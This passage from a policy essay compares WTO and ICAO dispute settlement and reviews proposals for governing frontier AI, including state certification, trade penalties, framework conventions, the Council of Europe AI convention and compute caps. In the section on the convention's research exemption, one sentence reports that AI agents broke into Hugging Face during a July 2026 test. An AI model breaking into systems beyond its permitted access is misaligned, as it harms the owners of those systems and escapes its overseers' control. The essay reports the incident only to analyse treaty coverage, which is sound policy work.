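The United States has also tried to escape a ruling by appealing to the non-functioning Appellate Body. On 30 January 2026, a panel ruled that tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act broke WTO rules because they rewarded companies for using American materials. Washington appealed. Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that Washington blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time at a meeting on 24 February.

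The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, denies that the dispute system has stopped working. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since appeals ended, but governments had filed about 590 in the previous 25 years, so the rate has fallen from roughly 24 a year to eight. The pandemic may explain part of the drop, but a government also has less reason to bring a case if it expects the loser to avoid complying with the ruling.

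Some governments accept rulings against them. In the two years to March 2026, WTO members adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal, and the parties settled eight others, according to a WTO release (EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). Governments also make ad hoc arrangements for individual disputes. After Indonesia asked to retaliate against the EU in a dispute over palm oil, the two agreed in June 2026 on the order of the remaining steps and allowed for appeal arbitration if they disagreed about compliance (EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026)).

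### The interim arrangement

In 2020, the EU, China, Brazil and other WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on an existing WTO article that lets governments settle a dispute by arbitration if they agree to, and MPIA members agree in advance. If one of them appeals in a case against another, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear the appeal and aim to decide within 90 days. Their award is final without a vote of the WTO's members, and the winner can enforce it like any other WTO ruling.

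The MPIA had 61 members by March 2026, though 28 of these are the EU and its member states. Together, the 61 members account for 60% of world trade, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026). The United States has not joined.

The arbitrators have decided only two appeals. In December 2022 they ruled mostly for the EU against Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe, though the EU later brought a second proceeding because it thought Colombia had not complied. In July 2025 they ruled against China, whose courts had forbidden companies to pursue patent cases in other countries. *Some MPIA Updates* (2025) explains that the outcome depended on whether the WTO's intellectual property agreement protects rights that other members enforce in their own territories. Türkiye, which was not a member of the MPIA, used a similar one-off agreement in a 2022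 dispute with the EU over medicines.

The arrangement has had only two appeals in six years. Okonjo-Iweala argues that its real success is its members' promise not to appeal into the void. That is reasonable, since a government that cannot escape a ruling has less to gain by appealing, but the promise has mostly bound governments that already wanted a working tribunal.

Talks on a permanent repair of the WTO's dispute system have produced little. In 2022, members set a deadline of 2024. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat who led informal talks, produced a draft text in February 2024, and Guatemala reportedly dismissed him within a week. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found no meaningful outcome on reform at the Yaoundé ministerial conference in March 2026 and no reported progress on disputes since December 2024.

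The chair of the WTO's dispute body restarted the talks in June 2026. In October, members discussed making panel reports final, which would close the void by abolishing all appeals. The United States was wary of even a record of the talks and cautioned against any future report summarising members' views, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

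### Who decides what counts as security

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, is a security exception. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations". Governments avoided testing this wording for decades. The United States reads it as self-judging, meaning that the state invoking the exception alone decides whether it applies.

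*Russia–Traffic in Transit* was the first case in which a panel ruled on whether it could review a trade restriction that a state justified on security grounds. Ukraine brought the complaint after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in 2016. Russia argued that the panel could not review its decision, and the United States supported that argument although it had no interest in helping Russia win. In April 2019 the panel rejected the argument and held that a panel decides for itself whether a war or emergency existed and whether the state acted during it. The state chooses its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measure must have at least a plausible connection to them. Russia passed this test easily because of its conflict with Ukraine, and neither side appealed.

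A dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia in 2020 showed that a government can fail even a lenient test of whether its actions serve its security. During the two countries' diplomatic break, Saudi Arabia had stopped a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers and had failed to prosecute pirates who sold its programmes. The panel accepted that the ban on lawyers could serve Saudi security, but saw no plausible link between security and the failure to prosecute the pirates.

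The American steel cases did more damage to the WTO. In March 2018, the Trump administration put duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that dependence on imports threatened national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye brought cases. In December 2022 the panels ruled for all four, holding that an emergency in international relations must be comparable in gravity to war and that a worldwide surplus of steel was not. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members left to hear the cases, and kept the tariffs.

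The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) calls litigation over essential security futile because no ruling will persuade a government to withdraw a measure it thinks necessary. It also argues that such disputes are political and harm the WTO as a negotiating forum. It proposes that members adopt a binding interpretation under which a panel would only note that a state had invoked the essential security exception. Adopting it would require the support of three quarters of the members. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article, describes the United States as largely alone in its hard line.

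The argument that review is futile has some force, since the steel rulings changed nothing. But the Russian case shows that a state with a real emergency can submit to review and win. And if states can excuse any tariff by mentioning security, they have promised almost nothing. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) adds that letting states judge their own security claims would give industrial policy an immunity that most developing countries could not use.

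The Biden administration had proposed a more useful version in December 2024. A state would still judge its own security needs, but other states that lost trade as a result could claim compensation without proving a breach. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) examines whether that proposal still stands.

### The ICAO Council as a court

Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the ICAO Council decides disputes between states about the Convention or its annexes that they cannot settle by negotiation. Either state can bring the dispute without the other's consent, and neither can vote on it. Either can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, or to a special tribunal if both agree. Articles 85 and 86 cover arbitration and the effect of an appeal, and Articles 87 and 88 set penalties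 affecting airspace access and voting rights.

The ICAO Council's members are governments, so the people who decide its disputes are diplomats who can take instructions. The Council grew from 36 seats to 40 in 2026, when an amendment that the Assembly had approved ten years earlier entered into force (ATCNews' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026)). The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) states that Article 84 does not turn the Council into "a judicial institution in the proper sense of that term".

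The ICJ made that remark in the Qatar cases. On 5 June 2017, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut relations with Qatar and closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar is a small peninsula next to three of them, so its airline lost most of its routes out. At a special session that July, the Council focused on emergency routes over the high seas, which gave some practical help within two months. Qatar filed a legal claim on 30 October.

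The four states objected that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged breach of other agreements, and that the airspace ban was a lawful response to it. They also argued that Qatar had not tried to negotiate. The Council rejected these objections in June 2018 by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and the four states appealed within a week. Three of them brought a parallel appeal under a separate agreement on air transit.

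The ICJ dismissed both appeals on 14 July 2020. It held that a disagreement about aviation is still an aviation dispute when it is part of a wider political conflict. Otherwise a state could escape almost any dispute clause by pointing to a wider conflict. The Court also found that Qatar had made a genuine attempt to negotiate within ICAO and that further talks had no reasonable prospect of success.

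By then 32 months had passed, and Qatar had established only that the Council could hear its case. In January 2021 the Gulf states ended the blockade through a political agreement at Al-Ula in Saudi Arabia, and the airspace reopened. The Council never ruled on whether the ban had been legal. The case may have added a little pressure, but the states' own interests and mediation by Kuwait and the United States seem to have mattered much more.

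### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council on 14 March 2022. They relied on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

The Council upheld its jurisdiction in March 2023. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024, complaining of bias and of ICAO's refusal to open its own investigation, according to Коммерсантъ's *МИД России*. The Council continued without Russia and found it responsible on 12 May 2025, then adopted the formal decision with its reasons on 30 June. It also called on Russia to negotiate reparations with the two governments.

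Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. According to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025), Russia argues that the Convention does not apply during armed conflict, that the Council had no jurisdiction and used the wrong standard of proof, and that the attack was not attributable to Russia. This is the first appeal to the Court against a Council decision on the merits. Russia filed its main written argument on 29 June 2026, and Australia and the Netherlands have until 29 January 2027 to answer. Under Article 86, an appeal suspends a Council decision of this kind, so Russia does not yet have to negotiate. The Court cannot rule before 2027, more than twelve years after the crash.

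In TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman complained that the ICAO Council's members represent states and are not independent judges. She is right, as the ICJ noted in 2020, but that does not mean the Council got the facts wrong. In 2022 a Dutch criminal court convicted three men over the attack, and in 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. Still, having governments decide the case gave Russia an easy objection that it could not have raised against independent judges.

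Iran is using a similar defence. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took it to the Council in January 2024 over Flight PS752, which Iranian forces shot down in 2020. Iran objected to the Council's jurisdiction, lost, and appealed to the ICJ in April 2025, according to its application (ICJ, 2025). As in the Qatar cases, a defendant can spend years contesting jurisdiction before anyone examines what it did.

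### Judges, delays and remedies

| | WTO panel | MPIA appeal | ICAO Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually three specialists | Three arbitrators | Governments other than the parties |
| Time taken | 22 months for the American tax credits, 56 for China's steel case | About 90 days after the panel stage | 39 months for MH17, before the appeal |
| Remedy | Change the rule or face trade retaliation | Same as for a panel | Finding of breach, with possible loss of votes or airspace |
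| How a loser can delay | Appeal into the void | Dispute whether it has complied | Appeal to the ICJ, which suspends most decisions |

The specialists who decide WTO disputes are faster and more independent than the governments that decide disputes on the ICAO Council, but their rulings are now easier to avoid. Appeals from the ICAO Council go to a court that still functions but takes years. Neither system would be fast enough to contain a dangerous AI model unless the tribunal could order a temporary halt before ruling.

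Governments also failed to comply with some rulings while the Appellate Body still worked. The agenda of the WTO's October 2026 dispute meeting listed eight old rulings that the losing governments had not carried out. One, from 2000, found that American law wrongly let bars and shops play music without paying the copyright owners. By June 2026, the United States had filed more than 240 status reports on that ruling without changing the law. Another concerned the EU's slow approval of genetically modified crops. The eight are a small share of the rulings since 1995 that required a change, but the list leaves out every ruling whose appeal is stalled because the Appellate Body no longer functions.

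### When a major power refuses

The steel and MH17 cases support the view that international courts fail when a major power objects. The United States kept its steel tariffs and disabled the tribunal that might have confirmed the rulings against them, and Russia withdrew from the MH17 case. The United States had brought 124 WTO cases, more than any other member, so a government that often uses a court will not necessarily protect it.

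The usual reply, that most disputes never involve a major power, is much weaker for trade if the United States, the EU and China all count as major powers. The United States has been a party to somewhat under half of all WTO cases, the EU has brought another 114, and China is often a party as well. The reply is true of WTO cases if only the United States counts, and governments settle most complaints about product rules in committee.

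Major powers sometimes submit to binding rulings. China agreed in advance to binding appeals, then lost one to the EU over patents. It could accept the loss because the case did not affect what it regards as vital to its security. The EU also changed its sardine rules after losing a case to Peru.

An AI treaty would produce fewer routine disputes to keep its tribunal in regular use. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so nearly every serious case would involve one of those two governments, and either could call it a national security matter. A tribunal could still settle disputes over incident reports, test methods and access for auditors. But drafters should not rely on Washington or Beijing accepting a ruling about a secret training run. They should make sure that the treaty's inspections and technical committees keep working if either government rejects the ruling, as the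 WTO's committees and ICAO's standard-setting have done.

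## The first designs for AI and the first AI treaty, 2023 to 2026

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out the first detailed design for governing frontier AI. It proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave each state to license its own companies. The design relies on a kind of threat that has often worked in aviation, where a government can rarely force a foreign regulator to improve but can keep that country's airlines out. It doesn't cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in private companies, and they thought arms control would take much longer to negotiate.

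### Certifying states instead of companies

The IAIO would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for data centres, AI companies and the national regulators that supervise them.
2. Each participating state writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them, probably through licences.
3. The IAIO checks whether the state's law matches the standards and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
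4. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those states.
5. After some lead time, a state must enforce these bans to keep its own certificate.

The last step is optional in the proposal, but it may be the cleverest part. Sanctions hurt companies in the country that imposes them, so each government would rather leave sanctions to others. A government that would lose its certificate for failing to enforce the rules has its own reason to enforce them, and governments would have to coordinate to avoid doing so.

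The plan would also have national regulators, not foreign inspectors, deal with developers, which should reassure governments that fear the theft of model weights or training methods. A state that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.

The plan borrows ICAO's audits of states' oversight systems and its practice of letting other governments act on the results. It also cites ICAO's technical panels as a way to draw on expertise that exists mainly in private companies.

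The second model is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, which audits its members in a similar way. Ports in other countries can detain or turn away ships registered in a state that falls short. Shipping is a useful precedent because owners can register a ship in almost any country, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have some of the largest registers. An AI company could also move to a state with weak rules. Certifying states makes such a move less attractive if the company needs customers in the states that enforce the bans.

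The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has a better way of grading countries. Its assessors examine a country's laws and also judge whether the country achieves eleven practical outcomes. In 2022, FATF reported that 52% of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% identified them effectively. ICAO's audits show a similar gap between adopting rules and fixing faults, so an IAIO that mostly read statutes would certify many states that should fail.

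FATF also puts pressure on governments without a treaty. It publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat those countries' customers with more suspicion. Trager and colleagues note that the IAIO would not need special treaty powers either, because states would comply to trade. That would make it quicker to set up, and they suggest that a small group of states could begin. But a state with a large market could drop its import rule after an election without breaching any agreement, and the regime would lose much of its force.

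Certifying a regulator also reveals little about any particular product. The FAA would surely have earned a certificate in 2017, the year it approved the 737 MAX, which was grounded in 2019 after two fatal crashes. Frontier AI has few products and each matters a great deal, so the IAIO would probably need some power to examine how a regulator had handled an individual model, even if that meant somewhat less secrecy.

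The 2023 proposal recommended that governments set milestones at a global summit and agree on the regime's structure within six months. Governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain that November and issued a declaration, but no state has founded an IAIO since.

### How many states would join

A simple model shows why a voluntary standard might attract few states and how a trade penalty changes that. It resembles models that the economist Scott Barrett has used since the 1990s to study environmental treaties.

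Twenty identical states each choose whether to comply with a safety standard. Complying costs a state 10, and each complying state gives all twenty, itself included, a benefit of 3. If *k* states comply, the payoffs are:

complying state = 3*k* − 10

any other state = 3*k*

A state that complies alone gives up 10 to gain 3, a net loss of 7, so it will not comply. If all twenty states comply, each gains 20 × 3 = 60 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 50.

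Now suppose that some states form a coalition, whose members comply only if this leaves them better off than if they all stopped. That requires 3*k* > 10, so a coalition needs at least four members before it does anything. Whether it holds together depends on what a member would get by leaving:

| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff after leaving | Does a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | No |
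| 5 | 5 | 12 | Yes |
| 10 | 20 | 27 | Yes |
| 20 | 50 | 57 | Yes |

If one of four members leaves, the other three would each get 9 − 10 = −1 by continuing, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. If one member leaves a coalition of five or more, the rest still find it worthwhile to comply, and the leaver still benefits from their efforts. Leaving reduces that member's benefit by 3 but saves a cost of 10, for a net gain of 7. Outsiders have no reason to join a coalition of four, because a fifth member's payoff would fall from 12 to 5. A working coalition is therefore stable only at four members.

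Each complying state adds 20 × 3 − 10 = 50 to the total, so the coalition of four produces 200 out of a possible 1,000. The sixteen states outside the coalition receive 192 of the 200.

Exclusion changes the result. Suppose that a state which leaves the full coalition also loses access to the members' markets, at a cost to it of *x*. It would get

19 × 3 − *x* = 57 − *x*

instead of 50, so it stays if *x* is greater than 7. Full membership is then stable. Nobody has to suffer the penalty, because nobody leaves.

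The penalty probably grows with the number of states that impose it, which makes it hard for a small coalition to attract members. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 for each member that closes its market to it, and wants to join only when the total penalty exceeds 7. That takes at least fifteen members. A state that left a coalition of twenty would face nineteen closed markets and lose 9.5, which is enough to keep it in. A coalition that starts with four members can impose a penalty of only 2, so it stays at four. The same sanction can therefore support a coalition of four or of twenty, depending on how many members it starts with.

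An entry-into-force clause can get the states past this point by delaying the duties and trade limits until sixteen states have ratified. A state then risks nothing by ratifying early. Once the treaty is in force, no member gains by leaving, and the other four states gain by joining.

In the model, states are identical, can see who complies, and decide on material interest alone. Each state's compliance is worth the same, and shutting a state out does not harm the others. The assumption of identical states fits frontier AI worst. Most of the benefit would come from two countries complying, while a state with no frontier developers could comply easily but would achieve little by doing so. Shutting out the United States would also deprive the others of many of the best AI models, so they might well give in first.

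The assumption that each state's compliance adds the same benefit may be too pessimistic for some risks. Suppose one careless state could cause a disaster that cancelled everyone else's efforts. If all twenty complied, each would still get 50, but a state that left would get nothing, so no penalty would be needed to keep all twenty in. Full membership would be fragile, though, because a state that expected even one other to cheat would have no reason to comply.

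### What the Montreal Protocol did about outsiders

The best precedent for such a penalty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To enter into force, it needed eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. AI drafters should copy the second condition, because it makes entry into force depend on whether the states that matter have ratified, not only on how many have. For frontier AI, the equivalent might be a share of the world's advanced training compute.

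Article 4 of the Protocol restricted trade with non-parties. From 1990, the parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later changes required them to ban exports to non-parties too. In 1991 they listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosol cans, and import bans on those products followed. The Protocol also required the parties to consider restricting goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they concluded that this was not feasible.

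That conclusion weakens the case for part of the IAIO proposal. Chips and model weights resemble the bulk chemicals, and an app that runs on a foreign model resembles the refrigerator. But a ban on goods whose supply chains contain uncertified AI would also seem to cover a shirt whose designer used a chatbot, or a car whose engineers used one to write code. Customs officers cannot detect such uses, and so many companies now use AI that the ban would cover a large part of world trade. A workable treaty would restrict only chips, access to models, and products that run on those models.

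Even a narrow ban would be harder to enforce than the one on chemicals because, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, software is harder to control than physical goods. A government could still stop large companies from selling access to an uncertified model, but it would struggle to stop people from running a copy.

The Montreal Protocol let a non-party keep trading if the parties found that it complied fully with the controls. An AI treaty should include the same exemption. The exemption encourages states that cannot ratify for domestic reasons to follow the rules anyway, and it helps answer the complaint that the trade limits punish outsiders merely for staying out.

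Every UN member had joined the Protocol by 2009, but the trade limits were not the only reason. South Korea exported cars and refrigerators, so it had reason to fear the limits when it joined in 1992. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries had created a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs and had promised it extra money if those two took part. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell. In the model, the fund and the substitutes reduced the cost of 10, while the trade limits raised the cost of staying out. Nobody has yet found a cheap substitute for a frontier model, so an AI treaty might need larger payments or stronger penalties.

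In support of trade measures, Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of research on treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. It found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. This is weaker support than it appears, because a treaty about trade differs from a safety treaty with a trade penalty. The review's other main result is more relevant. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to make other kinds of treaty more effective.

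### Goals first, duties later

A different group of proposals would start with a framework convention. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues argued for one in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), written for a Canadian think tank. Their treaty would cover AI's global benefits, its global risks and the decisions that affect everyone, with protocols added later. Singapore's 2026 proposal takes the same general form.

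In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas make the fullest legal case for a framework convention. They had earlier reviewed 49 proposals for AI institutions, and they complain that most such proposals rest on loose analogies and neglect treaty design. The usual alternative to a framework convention is a separate treaty for each problem, with no shared institutions, so governments would have to negotiate a new treaty whenever a new danger appeared. Under a framework convention, they could add a protocol when the science or the politics allowed it. States that are not ready for strict duties could also join at the start and take part in the discussions.

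The obvious objection is that governments sign the easy part, announce a success and postpone the duties that would cost them something. The record gives this objection considerable support:

| Subject | Framework treaty adopted | Protocol with specific duties | Protocol in force | Years from framework to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1985 | Montreal, 1987 | 1989 | 4 |
| Air pollution in Europe | 1979 | Sulphur, 1985 | 1987 | 8 |
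| Climate change | 1992 | Kyoto, 1997 | 2005 | 13 |
| Tobacco | 2003 | Illicit trade, 2012 | 2018 | 15 |

Even the four years that the ozone agreements took would be slow for frontier AI, and those agreements had unusual advantages. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after governments adopted the framework. The United States readily joined the climate framework but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so joining a framework is poor evidence that a state will accept its protocols.

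The framework did not necessarily cause these delays. Governments took thirteen years to bring emission limits into force, but without a framework they might have taken just as long or never agreed at all. The more specific danger is that a weak first treaty reduces public pressure for a strong one.

Villalobos and Maas accept that a framework convention on AI could be as ineffective as many earlier ones. They therefore recommend a hybrid with a wide scope but specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. The tobacco convention did something similar by setting general aims and also requiring health warnings on at least 30% of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet within three years.

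The hybrid is better than an empty framework, but it only partly answers the objection. The issues on which states already agree are usually the ones that require them to give up the least. A convention could probably include incident reporting and shared tests from the start, but would probably leave limits on training for later.

### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement is the most recent test of postponing the hard part of a treaty. WHO member states adopted it in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, but left to an annex how countries that share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens will receive vaccines and medicines in return. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to set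 out how this will work in practice.

Negotiators were supposed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex by May 2026, but that month they asked for more time (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Countries cannot sign the main agreement until the annex is finished. On 13 November, after another two weeks of talks, negotiators reaffirmed their commitment to finishing it for the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If they succeed, the agreement will open for signature two years after its adoption, and it will still need sixty ratifications.

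Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the September talks dealt with disputed points that look technical: the meaning of "pathogen with pandemic potential", the role of laboratories and genetic databases, and the make-up of an advisory group. The definition determines what countries must share, and the rules for laboratories and databases help determine who can use the material and on what terms. Some delegates saw no reason to hurry because so much depended on the details. An AI treaty that left the definition of a frontier model to an annex would have the same problem, since the definition would determine which companies had duties under the treaty.

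Unlike an ordinary framework convention, the Pandemic Agreement cannot take effect until its annex is agreed. Developing countries had reason to fear that if the main agreement took effect first, they would be expected to share pathogens while the promised vaccines were still under discussion. They kept their bargaining power by tying the two together. Countries without frontier AI developers might similarly refuse to help enforce an AI treaty until they know what access to models and chips they would get.

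If drafters let the framework start alone, the hard duties may never follow, but waiting for those duties could prevent the framework from starting at all. A reasonable compromise for AI would be to start incident reporting and the secretariat at once, because neither depends on the bargain, and to have trade limits and promises of access take effect together.

### Who may join the Council of Europe's convention

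Governments have concluded one binding framework treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

The Council's member states, the EU and the eleven non-member countries that helped draft the convention may sign it. The eleven include the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. Once the convention is in force, the Committee of Ministers can invite other countries to join, but only if every party agrees. China would therefore need an invitation to join a human rights treaty, and any party could block it.

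Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe's AI convention in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The signatories are fifteen of the Council's members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU signed for itself, and none of its 27 member states is listed separately.

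According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Only the EU, on 15 May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, on 28 October, have ratified it, according to the Council's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council had recorded no others by late November. The EU counts towards the five but is not a Council member, so the convention still needs three ratifications, at least two of them from member states. Even if all three came before the end of December, it could not take effect until 1 April 2027.

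That would be nearly 31 months after the AI convention opened for signature, about as long as the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime took from 2001 to 2004. The cybercrime treaty also started slowly but has since spread far outside Europe. Papua New Guinea joined in May 2026, as the Council of Europe reports, and Kazakhstan in October. The AI convention might spread in the same way, but that would take decades. The United States signed it on the first day, under President Biden, but the current administration has shown little interest in international control of AI.

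### What the convention requires and exempts

The duties concern the ways AI can harm people's rights. Articles 4 to 15 require parties to take measures to protect privacy, equality, human dignity and democratic processes, and to make someone accountable when a system does harm. People significantly affected by an AI system should be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision. These rules are sensible for cases such as a welfare office that uses software to refuse benefits. Most let each government choose the method, often through phrases such as "as appropriate".

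Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party must declare when it signs or ratifies whether it will apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Norway chose the full obligations, the EU will apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Nearly all frontier developers are private companies, so the convention's effect on them would depend mostly on this choice, which each government makes for itself and can change at any time.

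Two exemptions cover security. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention because the Council's founding statute excludes them from its work. A party also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The second exemption is broader than the WTO's security exception, because a WTO panel can at least examine whether an emergency exists, while the AI convention has no panel to do this.

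The exemption for research matters even more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless they are tested in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a very dangerous model and keep it in the laboratory, and the convention would not apply. The clause on testing might cover a test like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but by then the harm has happened. It is also unclear whether a company that uses an unreleased model internally has made it available for use.

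Article 16 comes closest to a frontier safety rule. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Parties must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. An engineered pandemic would violate the right to life, so one government could read the article to include catastrophic risks while another reads it to cover little beyond biased hiring software. The convention gives nobody the authority to decide which reading is right.

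### Supervision without a judge

The Conference of the Parties, in which each party has representatives, would supervise the convention. It can discuss problems, recommend interpretations, exchange information and consider amendments. It has no technical annex to update and cannot issue binding rules. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so any party could veto an attempt to tighten the text.

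Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards, on how it has applied the convention to public bodies and companies. It must also have an independent national body with enough powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance. This resembles what ICAO expects of an aviation authority, but no international auditor would visit. Each government would report on its own performance, much as aviation regulators did before the 1990s.

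The treaty has no compulsory procedure for disputes either. Under Article 29 (reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025), parties are to negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose, including the Conference, which can help them reach a friendly settlement. This arrangement is common in framework treaties, and it made the text easier to sign.

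### Why it is not a frontier safety treaty

The Council of Europe's convention contains no compute threshold, no agreed capability evaluations and no duty to secure model weights. Parties exchange information about serious risks only "as appropriate", with no duty to report incidents by a deadline. No inspector can check a laboratory or a data centre, and no party loses trade or access to chips if it fails to comply.

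These gaps are understandable, since the drafters set out to protect human rights and had to keep some very different governments in the negotiations. The convention could still be modestly useful to frontier safety. It would oblige parties to maintain competent oversight bodies, and Article 25 calls on them to share information about risks that arise in research, even though research is otherwise mostly exempt. The preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues, so the parties could in principle add a protocol on frontier models.

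The convention would be an awkward base for it, because China could not join without an invitation, the United States may never ratify, and military AI would remain outside. The European Parliament evidently wants another agreement as well. In November 2026, six months after the EU ratified the convention, the Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*.

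## Draft treaties that would limit frontier development, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers outside government have drafted treaties that would limit AI training, which the Council of Europe's convention does not do. They borrow mainly from arms control, where rival states have accepted numerical caps and foreign inspectors.

### A cap on computing power

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), one of the earliest texts and only a few pages long, would have states ban all AI systems, civilian or military, trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ would stay legal if their developers showed that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. Any state could join, and the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap.

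Parties would promise to negotiate later, in good faith, to create an agency that would verify compliance and adjust the cap. They would settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they chose. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, each have a veto. Until the agency existed, nobody could rule against either of them.

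The specific compute cap is also hard to defend. Scholefield and colleagues compared similar proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any fixed cap treats two models trained with the same compute alike, even if one is far more dangerous.

### Pausing when the auditors object

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty that uses a compute threshold to decide which models need checking, not which to ban. Developers could continue above the threshold unless the checks revealed an unacceptable risk, so the pause is conditional. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

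1. A developer that wants to train a model above the threshold comes under rigorous oversight.
2. Auditors examine the model, the developer's information security and its governance.
3. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, oversees the audits and judges whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, the institutes can pause development.

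The governance audit, the least familiar of the three, would cover a company's risk and emergency procedures and its "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing staff about how they understand risk. An AI developer with reassuring test results could still fail such an audit if its employees were afraid to report problems.

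Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to divide the model audits between accredited private firms and public auditors with security clearances. The firms would run routine tests that need only an ordinary user's access. The public auditors would test for the gravest risks, and may need access to the model's weights or permission to retrain it.

Governments can sign a conditional treaty without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, which is its main attraction. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can expect that the pause will never happen. But this postpones the argument until a developer has spent heavily on a particular model, when the developer's government has the most reason to protect it.

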